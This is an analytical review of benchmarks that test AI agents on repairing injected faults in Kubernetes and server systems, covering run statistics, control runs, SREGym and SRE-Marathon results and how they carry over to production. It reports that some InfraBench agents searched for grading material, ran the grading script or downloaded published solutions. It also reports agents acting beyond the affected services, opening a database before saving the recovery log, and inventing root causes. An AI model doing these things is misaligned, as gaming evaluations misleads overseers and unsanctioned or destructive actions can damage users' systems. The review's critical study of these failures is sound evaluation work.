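| 3 | ±7.7 points | ±6.0 points |
| 10 | ±6.5 points | ±3.3 points |
| Unlimited | ±6.0 points | 0 |

In this example, treating three runs of one problem as three problems implies a precision that would take an unlimited number of runs per problem. The 270 results are worth about 162 independent ones, according to a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, takes from survey research. The formula divides the number of results by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per problem (here 3) and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same problem (here 1/3).

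Problems can also be related, for example if they inject the same fault into different services. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error, which accounts for related questions, was about three times the simple one.

The agent-breakage study has the same issue because its 60 runs per arm cover only three scenarios. They measure the effect in those three better than in incidents generally. If each scenario counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the average effect of past reports is about −12 to +20 points. More runs of the same three scenarios would hardly narrow it.

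Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, to reduce the variation. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between problems. The live system would also still vary.

SRE-Marathon injects about sixty faults in a run, but they share one cluster and one schedule, so a single bad deployment can affect many of them. The simple ReAct agent scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 in three runs with different schedules. The first two runs used a one-machine cluster and the third used seven machines, so the change of cluster can't explain the 12.8-point gap between the first two. Tian and colleagues didn't repeat any of these schedules, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from the schedule and how much from chance.

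The stages of the score didn't rise and fall together either. The run that scored 7.3 had the highest repair rate, at 5.1% compared with 1.7% and 1.8% in the other two. With about sixty faults per run, that is roughly three repairs instead of one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Control runs

Testers can find many harness errors with four kinds of control run. In each, they know the right result in advance.

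| Control run | Expected result | Possible causes of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Every check passes throughout | An existing defect, an unstable cluster or a threshold that is too strict |
| Fault, no action | The fault's check fails until the end | The injection didn't work, the platform recovered or the check is too easy |
| Fault, scripted correct fix | The repair passes | The check is too strict or another fault is active |
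| Fault, scripted wrong fix | The repair fails | The check accepts a healthy reading without a repair |

Testers should also do some no-fault runs with an agent. An agent that expects an incident may "repair" a harmless oddity, and only runs without a fault show how often this happens.

The scripted correct fix should use the agent's tools and permissions, not the orchestrator's. For the wrong-port fault, the script would restore port 9090 through the agent's configuration tool.

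The wrong fix should be one an agent might try. If the fault is a wrong port, a script that restarts the service is a good choice. Testers may need several wrong fixes for one fault, since each can expose a different weakness in the check. Restarting the service tests whether the check relies on pod readiness, and raising an alert threshold tests whether it relies on alerts.

Odmark and colleagues criticize other researchers for not comparing agents with a disabled agent, but their own control arm disables only the old reports.

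A few control runs can't rule out an occasional error. Even if a scripted correct fix passes all 30 runs, the harness could still be rejecting up to about 10% of correct repairs, at 95% confidence. Running all four controls 30 times on each of 90 problems would take 10,800 runs. Three correct-fix runs per problem would take only 270, and if all of them pass, the average rate of false rejections across the problems is probably no more than about 1%. An individual problem could still have a much higher rate, so testers should spend extra control runs on problems where agents' results look surprising.

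## How well do agents repair injected faults, and how far does that carry over to production?

In SREGym, from May 2026, the best agent repaired the system in 78.5% of its runs. In SRE-Marathon, from September 2026, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Both benchmarks inject faults into demonstration applications on Kubernetes, and Claude Code and Codex took part in both. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in test conditions, so neither figure alone predicts how an agent would do in production.

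### SREGym's results

Clark and colleagues ran each of four combinations of agent and model on 90 problems, three times without noise and three times with it, for 2,160 runs. The newest model was a version of GPT-5.4 from March 2026, and the benchmark's leaderboard may have changed since.

| Agent and model | Repaired | Repaired, with noise | Diagnosed and repaired | Diagnosed and repaired, with noise |
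|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The choice of model made a large difference. Stratus repaired about half as many systems with Kimi K2.5 as with Sonnet 4.6, while Stratus and Claude Code were within three points of each other when both used Sonnet 4.6 without noise. Reading more data didn't reliably help. Without noise, Codex used about 2 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 used 0.8 million, but Codex repaired fewer systems.

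The next table compares the 34 older problems, from AIOpsLab and ITBench, with the 13 that cover new kinds of failure, such as hardware faults. All figures are from runs without noise.

| Agent and model | Repaired, older problems | Repaired, new failures | Diagnosed and repaired, older problems | Diagnosed and repaired, new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
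| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 41.0% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 46.1% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

For the three stronger combinations, the share of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a repair fell from roughly 58–64% on the older failures to 15–28% on the new ones. Clark and colleagues conclude that agents are much weaker at realistic failures, but much of the decline is in diagnosis. Claude Code repaired the new failures about as often as the older ones, while its rate of correct diagnoses fell from 74.5% to 38.5%. An operations team that mainly wants its service restored would therefore see a smaller decline than the one in the combined rate, and perhaps none with Claude Code.

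The figures for new failures are also rough, because 13 problems give only 39 runs per combination. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired the failure in 11 of 39 runs without noise and in 19 of 39 with it. Noise shouldn't help an agent, so chance probably explains much of that difference.

### The disk fault

The agents did especially badly on SREGym's disk problem, in which input/output errors crash the databases on one machine. Clark and colleagues examined nine runs without noise, three each by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex. No diagnosis scored above 0.22, or two of the nine checklist questions, and every diagnosis scored zero on the nature of the fault.

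The agents noticed the errors but blamed the software. Some blamed dropped connections from memcached, a cache that reads from the databases. Others decided that user traffic had overwhelmed the cache, or that the application should have handled the error more gracefully. None mentioned that the hardware might be defective or proposed the usual checks, such as reading the operating system's log with dmesg or the disk's health record with smartctl.

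Clark and colleagues conclude that the agents don't understand how hardware affects the applications running on it. This seems right for these runs, since an input/output error strongly suggests a fault below the application. But the simulated fault may be harder to diagnose than a real disk failure. The harness simulates damage on a healthy disk, so smartctl would presumably report no defect, and an agent that did run it could reasonably rule out the disk. A more realistic version would also simulate the evidence a failing disk leaves.

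### SRE-Marathon's results

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods on three applications. On each application, each of the nine methods that use a language model ran once with Kimi K2.5 and once with GPT-5.6 Luna. The harness injected no new faults in the last half hour of each run.

The table shows the share of faults that each method grouped into an incident, located and repaired, based on its better result from the two models.

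| Method | Model | Grouped | Located | Repaired | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| COCA | GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 28.0 |
| ORBIT | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 |
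| OpsMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 21.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |
| OpenSRE | GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.2% | 3.4% | 0% | 8.3 |

Runbook, which doesn't use a language model, came second. It made only about four repairs over three runs, so ranking the methods by repair rate means little. Only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages, one with Kimi K2.5 and two with GPT-5.6 Luna.

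Fixed rules also seem to explain Keep-agent's lead. Keep-agent and RAG use the same prompt and method of retrieving telemetry, and both make one model call per turn. The main difference is that rules group most of the alerts in Keep-agent, while the model groups them in RAG. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent scored about 18 points higher than RAG.

As faults accumulated, agents mostly responded by writing more reports. Tian and colleagues found that ReAct with Kimi K2.5 went from about 4 report calls per turn to more than 35, while its reads of the system's state rose only from about 9 to 14. Calls that could change the system never averaged more than 5.3 per turn for any method in any ten-minute period.

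### Why the two repair rates differ

SREGym tests whether an agent can fix a problem in half an hour, while SRE-Marathon tests whether it can keep up with a stream of problems.

| Condition | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Usually one | About sixty, with about six active at a time |
| Lifetime of a fault | Until the end of the run | 4 to 12 minutes |
| Time to work | Up to 30 minutes without a break | Up to 110 seconds, every 2 minutes |
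| Access | Any kubectl command | 19 specific tools |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |

Many of SREGym's repairs would have come too late in SRE-Marathon. Without noise, the average time to repair in SREGym ranged from 376 seconds for Codex to 1,349 seconds for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, with timed-out runs counted at the time limit. A fault in SRE-Marathon lasts between 240 and 720 seconds, and the agent first has to notice it. With Kimi K2.5, the methods that grouped many faults took a median of 146 to 189 seconds to detect one. On a 240-second fault, that leaves about 50 to 95 seconds for diagnosis and repair.

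The limit on each turn makes this harder. SREGym's agents ran 19 to 28 commands before their first change. At ReAct's pace in SRE-Marathon, that many commands would take roughly two or three turns, or four to six minutes, even if the agent ignored every other fault.

Tian and colleagues chose cheaper models because operations teams process large volumes of alerts every day, and they acknowledge that neither model is the most capable. This choice probably lowered the scores, but it can't explain the whole gap, because Kimi K2.5 was tested in both benchmarks. With the Stratus agent in SREGym, it repaired 40.4% of the systems, while in SRE-Marathon it repaired at most 2.3% of the faults with any method.

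Shorter runs also suggest that the conditions matter. Tian and colleagues gave ReAct, running on Kimi K2.5, five or ten faults and left every fault in place until the end.

| Faults per run | Runs | Located | Repaired | Grouped, located and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 6 | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| About 60 | 3 | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0% |

Tian and colleagues caution that these runs don't isolate the effect of load. The short runs also used a different cluster, benchmark release, fault schedule and interval between turns, and their faults lasted longer.

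The longer lifetimes may matter at least as much as the number of faults. No fault clears by itself in a short run, so as many as ten can be active by the end of a ten-fault run, compared with an average of about six in the main test. ReAct still repaired 18.3% of the faults in the ten-fault runs, but this was down from 50.0% in the other kind of short run, which suggests that additional faults also hurt. Testers could separate the effects by running the same faults on the same cluster with short and long lifetimes, and then varying how many are active at once.

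Real faults rarely disappear after twelve minutes, so SRE-Marathon's repair rate probably understates the share of faults these agents would eventually fix. A short deadline is still relevant to some services, because a service guaranteed to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 4.3 minutes in a 30-day month.

### Results with newer models

InfraBench provides some evidence of how newer models compare with those in SREGym. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and model, and the average scores, which include partial credit, ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. Claude Code scored 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6 (also used in SREGym), 77.2% with Sonnet 5, 83.1% with Opus 5 and 89.2% with Fable 5.

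SREGym's figures for Claude Code are therefore probably out of date. InfraBench can't show by how much, because its tasks include repairing storage systems, databases and network settings on ordinary servers rather than microservices on Kubernetes, and it gives agents full administrator rights.

A high average can also hide unreliable work. Claude Code with Fable 5 completed 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. It completed 10 of the 12 tasks when only the best of three attempts counted, but an operations team usually can't restore the system and try again.

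Some InfraBench scores may also be too high, because agents looked for the grading material. Gao and colleagues flagged 22 commands that did this, across 8 of the 18 combinations, and they disclosed the behaviour but kept the scores. One combination ran the grading script and read the files with the scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. The review flagged nothing for Fable 5, but that doesn't prove it behaved well.

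### Live systems or recordings?

Researchers disagree about whether live systems are also the best way to test diagnosis. The same injected fault can produce different failures in separate live runs, so Wang and colleagues argue that a difference between two agents' scores could come from the failures as well as the agents. Repeating the runs gives a better average, but the agents still don't get the same evidence.

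Live runs are also slow. Testing eleven models once on each of Cloud-OpsBench's 754 cases takes 8,294 runs. If setting up and restoring a live system took ten minutes per run, that work alone would occupy one cluster for about 58 days.

The recordings that Wang and colleagues use avoid both problems but still require the agent to decide where to look. In one case, the agent is told only that payments are failing. It has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service and read its logs, which show that the database is rejecting writes.

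Recordings also make it easier to grade an investigation, because testers know exactly what evidence was available. Wang and colleagues list the facts an agent needs to establish in each case and accept different ways of establishing them. The best model diagnosed 78% of the cases on one application and 68% on the other. But GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, respectively.

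Agents had similar problems in other tests of diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues report that in OpenRCA 2.0, agents named the correct service in 76.0% of cases, but found a verified causal path in 61.5% and the complete set of root causes in only 20.7%. In ORCA-bench, which has 1,079 on-call tasks, agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases. Access to source code changed every measure of performance, so agents may rank differently on a benchmark that withholds the code than at a company that provides it.

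Clark and colleagues object that a recording removes normal production conditions, such as changing state and incomplete signals, and turns troubleshooting into sorting through logs. This criticism fits a benchmark that gives the agent a folder of logs better than it fits Cloud-OpsBench. Their stronger objection is that an agent can't test a hypothesis by acting on the system and observing the response.

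SREGym's agents often change the system while diagnosing a fault. About a fifth of Codex's state-changing kubectl commands started temporary containers, which it used to test network connections from inside the cluster. A recording contains the result of such a test only if somebody ran the same test beforehand. Recordings therefore leave out part of diagnosis as well as all of repair.

SRE-Marathon's recordings of live runs make its scores reproducible, but they don't let another agent attempt the same incident. If one agent rolls back the checkout service at minute 10, the rest of the recording shows the system after that rollback. It can't show what would have happened if another agent had restarted the database instead.

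The part of a recording before the first change could still be used to test diagnosis. Testers could compare many agents on such recordings using few resources, then use live runs to find out which can repair the system.

### What differs in production

Production systems are much larger than the test systems. SREGym's largest application has 40 microservices, while Clark and colleagues note that companies such as Uber, Netflix and Meta commonly run thousands. With more services, an agent has more possible causes to investigate and more ways to cause damage elsewhere. A single virtual machine with 32 gigabytes of memory ran SRE-Marathon's main tests and hosted both simulated zones.

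A company's private software would also be less familiar to a model than these public applications, although the company could give the agent internal documentation that the benchmarks don't provide.

The mix of incidents also affects the result. In SREGym without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of all problems. Its rate was 66.2% on the 77 more familiar problems and 28.2% on the 13 that involved new kinds of failure. If half of a company's incidents were of the new kinds, the same agent would score about 47%.

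SRE-Marathon bases its mix of faults on high-severity incidents at one cloud provider in 2020 and 2021. Tian and colleagues call this the best public source they know of, but a smaller company may have fewer infrastructure failures and more mistakes in its own code. The mix may also have changed since AI systems began writing more code. Clark and colleagues cite a 2026 survey, reported by VentureBeat, in which 43% of AI-generated code changes needed debugging in production, though the survey did not measure incidents.

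Injected faults also tend to be more clear-cut than real ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that real incidents can develop gradually, result from a company policy or begin at an outside supplier. The agent may be unable to see the cause, and should then say what evidence is missing and call a person. An agent gets no credit for this in a benchmark where every problem has a known fault to fix.

Mistakes also do much less harm in a test. In SRE-Marathon, 21.7% of the ReAct agent's interventions with Kimi K2.5, and 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna, went beyond the services affected by the incident it was working on, but the users are artificial and the harness can rebuild the system afterwards.

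Some mistakes would be permanent in production. One InfraBench task asks agents to recover a database from a log of recent changes. Gao and colleagues found that in 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent opened the database before saving a copy of the log, which can destroy the data needed for the recovery. In the benchmark, the next attempt starts from a fresh copy.

Other differences could make the benchmarks harder than production. Tian and colleagues say they designed their schedule to stress agents, not to match the number of incidents in a typical hour. A company could also limit an agent to the kinds of incident it handles well. An agent could therefore do better or worse at a particular company than on the benchmarks.

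Clark and colleagues describe a high SREGym score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent is safe to use in production. A high score is clearly not sufficient, but calling it necessary seems too strong. An agent that is only allowed to restart one well-understood service would fail most of SREGym's problems, yet it could be safe and useful in that job.

### Evidence from production

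Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by where it comes from. Benchmarks rank lowest, then replays of past incidents, then deployments and user studies. The highest grade requires a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harmful side effects. They argue that nobody should claim more for a system than its highest level of testing supports.

By this standard, there is little evidence for autonomous repair. Their audit covers 22 systems, with a search cutoff of August 2026. Twelve have evidence from a deployment or a user study, but mostly for giving advice or investigating. The two systems that can change a service are Nissist, which has a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and Stratus, which has only benchmark results. Neither has a controlled comparison in production.

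The best production evidence in the survey is for Narya, an older system that predicts failures and takes preventive action. Zhao and colleagues describe fifteen months of measured outcomes, including nine production experiments. They attribute the quality of this evidence to Narya's small set of permitted actions and its strict safety conditions. A general agent with a command line would be much harder to evaluate this way.

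Vendors have begun to cite benchmark results in product announcements. According to Clark and colleagues, the October 2026 releases of Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0 both report results on SREGym. Datadog advertises "frontier performance at a fraction of the cost". Buyers should treat these as unverified claims until someone independent repeats the tests. They should also ask which version of the benchmark the vendor used, whether the runs included noise, and whether the developers trained the model on SREGym's problems.

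Even an independently confirmed score would be useful to a buyer only if agents that do better on the benchmark also do better in production. Some indirect evidence gives reason to doubt that they do. Zhao and colleagues report that older methods of finding root causes transfer poorly from synthetic to real systems. The order of two agents can also change within a single benchmark when the underlying model changes. In SRE-Marathon, Claude Code scored higher than Codex when both used Kimi K2.5 (13.4 against 8.1) but lower when both used GPT-5.6 Luna (14.3 against 20.4), although chance could explain some of this reversal.

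A direct test of whether benchmark results carry over to production would randomly assign real incidents to agents with known benchmark scores. It would measure how often each agent restored the service, how long it took and what else it damaged. The study would need about 385 incidents per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repair rates of 60% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need more than a handful of agents, since two unrelated rankings of four agents have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

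A company could begin with what Zhao and colleagues call shadow mode, in which agents investigate live incidents while people make all the changes. This would show whether benchmark scores predict good diagnoses on real incidents without putting customers at risk. To learn whether the scores also predict successful repairs, the company would have to let the agents make changes. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of reversible actions on a small part of the service.
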